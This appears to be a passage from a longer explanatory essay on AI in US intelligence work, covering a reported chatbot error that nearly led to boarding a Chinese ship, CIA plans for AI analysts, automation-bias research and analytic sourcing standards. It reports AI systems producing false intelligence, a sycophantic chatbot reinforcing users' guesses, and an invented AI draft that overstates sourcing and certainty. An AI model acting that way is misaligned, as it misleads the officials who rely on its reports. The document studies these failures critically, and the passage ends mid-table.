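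CNN revealed the incident on September 18, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The government has not published the intelligence report or its own account, so nearly everything known about the case comes from CNN's four unnamed sources.

### What CNN reported

The false report began with an analyst in Special Operations Command, which oversees US commando forces. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military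 officials.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that, just before the planned operation, "officials dug deeper into the report" and learned that the analyst had used AI. CNN did not name these officials or explain what made them look. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. That is probably a misreading, because CNN says such an analyst put the report together.

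CNN was careful about how many people supported each claim:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship. | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it. | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air. | One of those two, and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". | One source |
| Similar AI errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. | One source |

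Within a day, other outlets were attributing CNN's claims less carefully. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributed the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) attributed the claim of similar errors to "sources", in the plural. The many other articles about the ship all repeat CNN's story, so they do not corroborate it either.

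### What is unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not report where the ship was going. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage, which is likely, but gives no source.

Nobody has identified the chatbot, which could have been a commercial product or a government system. It processed classified intercepts, so it probably ran on a government network, unless the analyst broke security rules by pasting them into a public website. The distinction may not matter much for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The distinction matters more for an investigation, because a government system is more likely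 to have kept a record of the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers.

How the chatbot went wrong is also unknown. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so it may have drawn a false conclusion from true statements. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, a public website explains that uranium enrichment plants use them, and an intercept mentions that the buyer once supplied an Iranian state company. A chatbot could combine these into "the ship is carrying pumps for Iran's enrichment program", even if the pumps are for a food-packing plant. The chatbot could also have matched the manifest to intercepts about a different ship, or invented the material.

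The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgment. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found no such chemicals. The incident caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. An armed boarding without China's consent in the middle of a war would have been riskier, but several more things would have had to go wrong after it before the two countries were at war.

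### The official response

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The news agency AFP also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and got no immediate reply.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked for inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate. The senators cited the aborted boarding and a separate report that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. The two cases need different remedies. Correct source records might have exposed the false claim about the ship, but at Minab, if the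 report is right, the records themselves were out of date.

The letter does not confirm the incident. The senators cited "a public report" and referred to a "potential" AI hallucination, and IANS notes that the material they released did not independently establish either failure. The senators also said the Pacific command distributed the false intelligence, whereas the fuller retellings of CNN's story say only that the underlying information came from the command.

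In late October, the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that their questions covered document retention, contracts with AI companies and cybersecurity. Document retention matters because without the chatbot's original answer, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the error arose in the first AI step or the second. No inspector general seems to have published findings.

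### Why the second AI step mattered

The second step added no evidence about the cargo, but it probably made the claim more persuasive. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Ynet describes the document as a kind that military decision makers are used to trusting.

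That trust made sense when people wrote every report. Someone had to identify the source, fill in the fields and choose the wording, and a colleague often read the result. The layout did not prove that anyone had done this properly, but few people would put that much work into presenting a guess.

AI removes that effort. Suppose analysts properly check half of the claims they consider. If they write up 90 percent of the checked claims and 10 percent of the unchecked ones, a reader of a formatted report can be 90 percent sure that someone checked its claim. If AI makes formatting so easy that analysts also write up 90 percent of the unchecked claims, the figure falls to 50 percent. The reader then learns nothing from the format, but may keep trusting it out of habit for years.

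The invented football match in Birmingham similarly gained authority as it moved from an email to a tactical plan to a report. In the ship's case, a single analyst could put the chatbot's error into official format.

The second step may also have changed the content. If the chatbot first wrote that the cargo was "consistent with" nuclear components, the request for a standard report could have led it to write that the ship "is carrying" them. But nobody outside the government has seen either text, and the first answer may have been just as confident as the report.

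It is also uncertain whether the format persuaded anyone. During a war with Iran, commanders had reason to take a claim about nuclear components seriously in any form, and they might have feared losing the ship if they waited. An informal message would probably have caused alarm too, but its recipients would have been more likely to ask the analyst how he or she knew.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

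The incident followed a push to spread AI through the US military. In January 2026 Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which aims to create an "AI-first" force. According to the memo announcing it, quoted in the Jerusalem Post, all three million of the department's soldiers and civilian staff would get direct access to leading AI models, including on classified networks. Schuler says the strategy covers decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In his speech on the strategy, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

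Supporters of AI make the serious argument that the United States collects far more intelligence than its analysts can read, and that a report is useless if nobody reads it in time. AI can also help commanders choose targets and move forces faster, and officials say the United States must not be slower than China if the two ever fight. During the Gulf of Tonkin incident, a system that matched boat numbers across intercepts could have raised doubts about the supposed attack hours before Johnson approved the air strike.

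Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in KSL NewsRadio's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* that the public often underestimates how cautious the armed forces are about new technology. She argues that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes not hitting the wrong target. The officials who looked again at the ship's cargo showed that caution.

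But the argument for speed applies to some steps more than others. A cargo ship sailing at 20 knots covers about three nautical miles in ten minutes. Aircraft and a boarding team take much longer than that to prepare, so someone could have checked the manifest in the meantime without delaying the operation.

The Pentagon has principles that require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different organizations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A source told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Geo News reports that CNN's sources also warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking. Shen Yi, a Chinese academic, made much the same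 point to the state-run *Global Times* (Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The Pentagon's principles rely on people to use judgment, so it matters how often people notice that a machine is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 percent of the events they were supposed to catch, while those with an aid noticed only 59 percent when it failed to alert them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

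Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias in national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

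This result makes a plan to give AI to three million people look risky, because brief training could move many of them from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public judging pictures, and an intelligence analyst reading a manifest might behave differently.

The evidence from officials seems more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. They did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. But the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

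The ship's report did not look AI-generated, and its readers apparently thought an analyst had written it, so the danger was that they would trust it as they would a colleague's work. A label might have warned them, but labels have had limited effects. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays, all of it written by human experts but some of it labeled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice with the AI label lower in quality, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. People may therefore follow AI's mistakes even when they say they trust it less.

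Expertise offers some protection against AI errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
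| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the AI was right, but it more than doubled the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The groups were small, so the exact gap between them is uncertain.

Training in AI has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnoses scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for physicians whose advice had no errors.

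Time pressure is harder to study because it makes people less accurate with or without AI. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people stop examining an AI's answers and adopt them as their own. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether a chatbot's answers were right. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance but did not remove the chatbot's effect on accuracy. Using the chatbot also made people more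 confident, even after it had misled them.

If those figures held for intelligence work, a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time would raise overall accuracy by 23 points, and managers would have good reason to expand its use. Meanwhile, analysts would become worse at catching the chatbot's remaining errors, one of which could be in a report about nuclear components. Supporters and critics of fast adoption could therefore both be right about the effects they see.

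A chatbot may also strengthen an analyst's existing suspicion of a ship. Defense One describes a Princeton paper, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from a chatbot. People who received unbiased examples found the rule five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, which tended to reinforce their first guess and make them more confident in it.

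In most of these experiments, the participants could see the evidence. The radiologists had the mammogram, and the students had the other instruments. The officers who received the ship report seem to have had only its text until someone investigated further, so even an alert officer could not have noticed a conflict with the manifest.

### What would have exposed the error in minutes

A reviewer needed a way to separate what the manifest listed from what the chatbot concluded. For the invented cargo of pumps, the report could have included a table like this:

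| Claim | Basis | Person who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The intercepts are about this ship. | The ship's registration number appears in both the manifest and the intercepts. | Analyst |
| It is carrying 40 vacuum pumps. | Manifest, line 14 | Analyst |
| The pumps are for a nuclear weapons program. | Chatbot's conclusion; no direct source | Nobody |

A commander could see within seconds that the only unchecked claim was the reason for boarding the ship. The reviewer could then open line 14, in both the original language and translation, and ask a nuclear equipment specialist whether the model number fits any known enrichment design. The registration number matters because ships can share or change names, but each ship keeps its seven-digit International Maritime Organization number for life.

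The reviewer would also need the analyst's exact question and the chatbot's full first answer. If the analyst had asked "Which items on this manifest could be for a nuclear program?", the chatbot might have listed possibilities that the second step turned into a finding. Comparing the two texts would show whether this had happened.

The table would fail if a model filled in the last column, because a chatbot that can imitate the format of a report can also write "Analyst" under "Person who checked it". That entry should therefore come from a person who logs in and opens the manifest, and the system should record that they did. The record would show only that someone had opened the document, and a hurried analyst might still glance at line 14 and approve the chatbot's reading. For an operation as risky as boarding a Chinese ship, it would be safer to have a second person read the manifest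 and write down what the cargo appears to be before seeing the chatbot's answer.

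## The CIA's AI-written report and its plans for AI in analysts' tools

In the same spring as the false report on the Chinese ship, the CIA disclosed that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced this on April 9, 2026, at a Washington event on AI and intelligence. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. These assistants would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, sort incoming material, identify trends and check drafts against the agency's analytic standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

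Ellis also said the assistants would not "do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having the assistants draft key judgments. In 2002 the key judgments on Iraq reduced the Energy Department's objection about the aluminum tubes to one sentence. Such cuts determine what most officials will learn about a disagreement. If a model writes the first draft, it makes these cuts before the analyst has considered them, and she has to notice what is missing.

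### What the CIA has kept secret

The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, its readers, the model that wrote it or whether its judgments were right. It is also unclear how much people contributed. Government Executive says only that the agency used AI to generate the report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credits Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement. Presumably a person still chose the question and gave the system access to its sources.

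Ellis's phrase "intelligence report" could also mean either a raw report or a finished assessment. It covers both a program that puts each night's intercepts into a standard format and one that judges whether a country will invade its neighbor, though an error in that judgment would be far harder to spot.

The figure of 300 projects is just as vague. The Decoder says that the CIA "tested" them, in areas such as data processing and translation, but many tests never lead to a tool that analysts use. One publicly known system, OSIRIS, uses language models to summarize open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that CIA analysts are still working out how to validate and cite what AI contributes. They have to decide how much confidence to attach to a machine's conclusion, and how to show readers which parts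 of an assessment are a person's judgment. The CIA had not publicly answered these questions when it produced its first AI report.

### Machine-made reports with a label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the US government, began circulating machine-made reports earlier. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency put a border around each one with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) (Freedberg, 2025, *‘No human hands’*, Breaking Defense). Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know that no person had touched what they were looking at.

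The report on the Chinese ship apparently carried no such label. But a label suits NGA's products better than it would suit most CIA assessments. If a commander doubts a machine's count of the aircraft at a base, someone can recount them in the image, but nobody can settle a dispute about what a foreign leader intends by looking at an image.

Most CIA drafts will also be written jointly by a model and an analyst. If the analyst changes only three words of an AI draft, a label like NGA's, which says no person touched the product, would no longer be true, but the reader would need the warning just as much. A record of who checked each claim, as in the example of the ship's cargo, would be more useful than such a label.

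Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, wants to go further. In May 2026 she said NGA was finishing a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). She had also set up an office to bring in commercial technology faster.

Much less is public about British intelligence agencies' use of AI. In September 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, wrote in the *Financial Times* that both services used generative AI for tasks such as summarizing. No British agency appears to have announced an AI-written report or a plan as detailed as Ellis's, but British agencies rarely discuss their methods, so this is weak evidence that they are behind the CIA.

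### Ratcliffe's case for taking risks

On June 30, CIA Director John Ratcliffe defended the speed of the agency's plans, arguing that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). Before his tenure, he said, the CIA could take 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. He now wants most purchases done within six months, and the agency had made nearly 400 in half a year.

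That is a good reason to buy faster, because an analyst who waited three years for a language model would get one much weaker than the chatbot on her own phone. Ratcliffe's plan to "experiment, and course correct as we go" is less convincing for assessments, because the agency can correct only the errors it discovers. Curveball's reports began arriving in 2000, and the CIA did not recall them until 2004.

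Ratcliffe also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". But Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the guidelines for AI tools did not directly address how much human involvement the tools would require. Involvement could mean anything from spending two hours checking an AI draft against its sources to skimming it and clicking "approve".

In the same speech, Ratcliffe announced a "data sprint" to standardize the CIA's records and make them easier to search. It drew less notice than the rest of the speech but may do more for accuracy. The records could also include a permanent code for each source, which the agencies lacked in the Curveball case.

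### The argument in the CIA's own journal

The CIA also publishes *Studies in Intelligence*, a journal in which officers and scholars, some using pen names, express their own views rather than the agency's. In several recent articles, they disagree about how far AI should change analysts' work.

William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, thinks the greatest danger is moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he warns that without radical change the US agencies could become obsolete before they know it. He had explained why in *Agile Analysis* (2023), three years before Ellis's speech, pointing out that governments no longer have intelligence collection almost to themselves. Commercial satellite images led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022, and companies can now intercept signals from space. He expected written papers, even the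 President's Daily Brief, to become obsolete, and saw analysts' expertise and creativity as the agencies' real asset. He proposed a seven-step process in which analysts, collection specialists, data engineers and programmers produce assessments together.

The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* agrees that the agencies supply a rapidly shrinking share of the information that decision makers receive. This threatens the routine written summary, which an official can now get from a public chatbot in a minute. It does not make the agencies obsolete, because an agent's account of a secret meeting is valuable however many satellite images an official can buy. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the journal, proposes replacing the old sequence of collecting, analyzing and publishing with teams of people and AI systems that work continuously on live data.

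In the June 2026 issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (Vol. 70, No. 2), Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argues that the agencies have concentrated on how to adopt AI when the harder problem is how to govern analysis that AI has already changed. Previous technology gave analysts more data or delivered it faster, but people still did the reasoning. Generative AI enters the work earlier, when the analyst is deciding what the problem is and which explanations to consider.

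Suppose an analyst asks what a troop movement might mean, and the model lists three explanations, an exercise, a bluff or an invasion. She will probably sort the evidence under those three. If the real explanation is a mutiny, she may never look for signs of one, even though she wrote every word of the assessment herself. She may also consult the model at each later stage, so its first list can keep influencing her work.

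Pfaff expects harm to the institution as well as to individual assessments. Analysts may trust fluent text too much and pass on explanations they do not fully understand. Under time pressure, they may end up checking the AI's reasoning instead of doing their own. Junior analysts learn judgment by arguing over drafts with experienced colleagues, and AI could reduce that contact. It could also push everyone towards the most common interpretation.

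She argues that AI cannot think or create new knowledge, and adds that asking a language model will confirm this. The argument fails because a model's description of itself is weak evidence and the claim about AI's abilities is out of date. Her case does not depend on this argument, however, because a model that reasoned well would influence analysts at least as much as one that did not.

In *AI and expertise*, William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, defines intelligence as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so she delegates both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who gives work to AI is passing on part of a job that someone else gave her, and the policymaker may not know that AI did some of the work.

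Martin's definition suggests that an analyst can safely delegate a task if she could tell when the result was wrong. She can delegate a translation if she reads the language, or the sorting of reports if she regularly checks a sample of the rejected ones. She can let a model draft a key judgment only if she has read the evidence behind it, and that reading takes up much of the time the model would save.

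This rule is stricter than Pfaff's own view, since she considers translation and filtering large datasets suitable for AI. Both tasks can decide the outcome, as at the Gulf of Tonkin, where a mistranslation turned two lost comrades into two lost ships. But Pfaff could reasonably object to dividing the work neatly into tasks, because an analyst can check that a summary is accurate and still not notice that it has changed how they understand the problem.

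Schlickenmaier's strongest answer to Pfaff is that caution has risks too. If the official tools are slow or poor, staff will find others, as West Midlands Police did with Copilot. Pfaff could answer that Schlickenmaier's plan depends on expertise that new analysts may not acquire if a model writes their early drafts. Neither can settle this yet, because it takes years to train experts and as long to notice a lack of them. The CIA could gather evidence at little expense by having some junior analysts write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. After a year or two, it could compare their unaided work with that of colleagues who always started from an AI draft.

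Pfaff's proposals include disclosing what AI contributed and which instructions produced it, protecting dissent, using several models and keeping logs that auditors can examine. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes logs as an advantage of AI over older methods, because the tools can record each analytic step, whereas a conventional assessment shows only the result.

### The 19 products withdrawn as biased

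Who controls such tools matters more when the agencies' leaders and their critics disagree about what counts as bias. On February 20, 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 of its products. The CIA (2026) said that the products broke its analytic standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which criticized the 1984 estimates on the Soviet war scare under an earlier name, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of assessments from the past decade. An internal review led by Ellis agreed with the board's findings.

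Ratcliffe released redacted versions of three of the products. One, from January 2015, was about pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from July 2020, during President Trump's first term, argued that pandemic shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development. The third, from October 2021, was about women who helped radicalize and recruit violent white extremists. Ratcliffe said the products fell short of the impartiality the CIA must uphold, and that the agency has a responsibility "to correct the record".

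An agency should withdraw bad work, as the DIA should have done with the fabricator's report in 2002. But the DIA had evidence that its source was lying, while the CIA's announcement does not identify a false statement in any of the 19 products, and outsiders cannot judge the 16 that remain secret. Ellis's review adds less corroboration than it seems to, because it covered only products already chosen by the board, whose members the president appoints. Such a review could clear some of those products but would not find any with the opposite bias that the board had missed.

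Ratcliffe and Trump had vowed to root out an alleged left-wing tilt in the agencies, according to a news story that the blog Simple News Channel (2026) reposted. Critics think the greater danger is that punishing some analysts will silence others. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes a campaign of firings and canceled security clearances that is teaching analysts that "silence is the only job security".

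A 2025 case illustrates the dispute. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates National Intelligence Estimates, had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. This contradicted a claim Trump had used to justify deportations. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, while her critics said the dismissals politicized it. *The New York Times* reported emails in which her acting chief of staff had asked for changes to the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The council kept its main conclusion.

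Both accounts could be partly right. Some of the 19 products may have been poor, and analysts may still have concluded from their withdrawal that certain subjects are dangerous. Any such effect would be hard to measure, because papers that analysts are afraid to write leave no record. The CIA could answer some of the suspicion by publishing the standard each product violated and the passage that violated it. Analysts could then see whether a product was withdrawn because of its argument or its subject.

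### Who writes the checker's instructions

Ellis led the internal review of the 19 products, and seven weeks later he announced that AI would compare drafts with the agency's standards. No public evidence connects the review to the AI plan, but the leaders who decide what counts as bias will presumably also decide what the software checks for.

An automated checker of this kind is a language model that receives a draft and written instructions, perhaps a page long, and returns a list of problems. A supervisor who dislikes a conclusion can influence the drafts she reviews, but her colleagues elsewhere in the agency will have other preferences, some of which will cancel out. A new line in the checker's instructions affects every draft in the agency the next morning, always in the same direction.

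These invented instructions show how that could happen:

| Instruction to the checker | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Flag every judgment that depends on a single source. | Welcome and unwelcome judgments face the same test. |
| Flag language that could seem political. | Some subjects attract objections however good the evidence is. |
| Require a second source for any claim that a US operation failed. | Bad news becomes harder to publish than good news. |
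| Remove repeated expressions of doubt. | Every assessment sounds more certain. |

Only the third is openly biased. The last resembles the style instruction that removed "we assess" from the 2002 white paper on Iraq. Adding the 19 withdrawn products to the second as examples of political writing could make it worse. The three that have been published all concern women, sexuality or contraception, so a model might learn to object to those subjects instead of to weak arguments. There is no sign that the CIA has added them. Vague instructions also leave more room for sycophancy.

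Written instructions are much easier to inspect than a supervisor's hint, which may leave no record. The agency can save every version of a checker's instructions, along with who changed it, when, and who approved the change. An inspector could compare the versions in an afternoon.

She could also test the checker with pairs of drafts that use the same sources but reach opposite conclusions, one saying that an air strike delayed a weapons program by years and the other by months. Suppose she runs 200 pairs, and the checker objects only to the draft with the unwelcome conclusion in 30 of them and only to the draft with the welcome one in five. An even-handed checker would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 45,000 tests. This test would be difficult to run on a human supervisor, who would soon guess what the inspector was doing if given 200 such pairs.

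A log of the checker's instructions would not fully explain what it flags, because the company that trained the model also influenced that. Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and he wants several suppliers. He spoke during a dispute in which the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to ease its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Having several suppliers would also help with bias, because an inspector could give the same drafts to different companies' models and examine the cases where they disagreed. But this comparison might well miss bias caused by slanted instructions if the agency gave the same ones to every model.

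The log would also be of little use if only the people who write the instructions could read it. The CIA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees would need access that the director could not withdraw. Even they could misread the log, because analysts will soon learn what the checker objects to and stop writing it. If objections fell from 60 a month to 3, the drafts might have improved, or analysts might have stopped submitting unwelcome ones. To tell the difference, the agency would have to save each analyst's draft from before she first ran the checker, and those drafts would still omit the judgments she had decided not to write down.

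## Sourcing and analytic standards, and whether AI drafts can meet them

The analytic standards that the CIA wants its AI assistants to apply are almost twenty years old. Congress demanded them after intelligence agencies failed to stop the September 11 attacks and then misjudged Iraq's weapons. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence. According to a passage quoted by ODNI, it required the director's office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished assessments are "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", based on all available sources and properly argued. The law also required reviewers to check whether assessments "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments", according to NIU.

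ODNI turned these demands into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. ODNI's directive has five broad standards, and the fifth contains nine detailed ones. Applied to the invented missile shipment that the shipping clerk reported, they would require the following:

| Standard | What it means for the missile assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Explain that the clerk heard the story from his cousin. |
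| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood that missiles arrived, and the reasons for doubt. |
| 3. Assumptions and judgments | Keep the reported crates apart from the conclusion that they held missiles. |
| 4. Alternatives | Consider whether the crates held drilling pipe. |
| 5. Relevance | Explain what the missiles would mean for US forces. |
| 6. Argument | Put the main judgment first and mention evidence against it. |
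| 7. Change | Point out if last month's assessment reached a different conclusion. |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows. |
| 9. Visual information | Include the satellite image if it helps. |

An assessment could follow most of these rules and still contain no clear judgment. Under the eighth standard, analysts therefore should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. According to Riehle, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee admitted in its 1951 review of its own work that it had worded some judgments "somewhat equivocally" and so left itself a wide margin of error. A language model told to add more caveats could easily produce equivocal judgments too.

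### What "probable" means

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA office behind the estimate, what odds he meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

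Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that gave each term a numerical range, so that "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. Kent's 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes the resistance to it. "Mathematicians" like himself wanted fixed meanings, while "poets" thought numbers made estimates look more precise than they were. The agencies did not adopt his scale. In January 1976 the DIA experimented with printing percentages in two of its main series of reports, but the agencies had no required common scale until much later. Directive 203 now requires one, and Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains a separate "probability yardstick".

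| Kent | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Very likely: 80–95%; likely: 55–80% | Highly likely: 80–90%; likely: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Very unlikely: 5–20%; almost no chance: 1–5% | Highly unlikely: 10–20%; remote chance: 0–5% |

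The American ranges share endpoints, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 55 percent can choose between "roughly even chance" and "likely". The British scale separates neighboring terms with six five-point gaps, but an analyst who estimates 52 percent has no word for it and has to move her estimate up or down.

The differences matter when allies share assessments. A British analyst who puts an event at 42 percent will call it a "realistic possibility", but on the American scale 42 percent is "unlikely". An AI system that converts British reports for American readers cannot choose the correct American term without the original percentage. Given only "realistic possibility", it may write "roughly even chance" for one report and "unlikely" for the next, although the British analysts meant the same probability.

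A scale also helps only if readers use it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people. Readers' interpretations moved substantially closer to the official meanings only when the range appeared in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up box worked much less well. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* argues that the American scale needs revision, but Wintle's result suggests the agencies could improve readers' understanding a good deal just by printing the existing ranges beside the words.

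Software could add those brackets to every draft. But if a model wrote "very likely" only because assessments often contain the phrase, the brackets would give the reader a range that nobody had estimated.

### What a source note must contain

ODNI's Directive 206 requires a numbered endnote whenever an assessment quotes a source or part of the analysis depends on one. The note must include who produced the report, when, how to find it again, the classification, and any page number.

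Two of the less prominent rules address old failures. Analysts should cite the most original usable source, not a later summary, which makes circular reporting easier to spot. They should also take the description of a secret source from the raw report, and they must flag and explain any substantial change, such as replacing "a source with indirect access" with "a reliable source".

If a source might disappear, such as a web page or chat transcript, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year. In a crisis, it may issue an assessment without full sourcing if it reissues it with the sources within 30 days. That may be unavoidable, but armed sailors could have boarded the Chinese ship long before the sourced version was due.

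### An AI draft of the missile assessment

Suppose a language model receives the clerk's report, a description of the satellite image and the allied service's report, and drafts this paragraph:

> We assess with high confidence that Country A very likely received twelve missiles on March 3 (note 1). A reliable source watched the crates come off the freighter (note 1), and satellite images and an allied service independently confirm the delivery (notes 2 and 3). The missiles will let Country A strike US bases by the summer.

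All three notes lead to real documents, and the paragraph reads well. It still breaks the rules in at least seven places:

| Problem | Standard | What or who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The first sentence combines a confidence level with a likelihood. | Uncertainty | A word search |
| The last sentence has no source and no estimate of likelihood. | Sources, uncertainty | A simple program |
| The clerk did not watch anything. His cousin told him. | Sources | A model that compares the sentence with the report |
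| The image shows crates, not missiles. | Assumptions and judgments | A model, or an analyst who opens the image |
| The draft offers no other explanation. | Alternatives | A model can notice the gap, but someone has to find the customs record of drilling pipe. |
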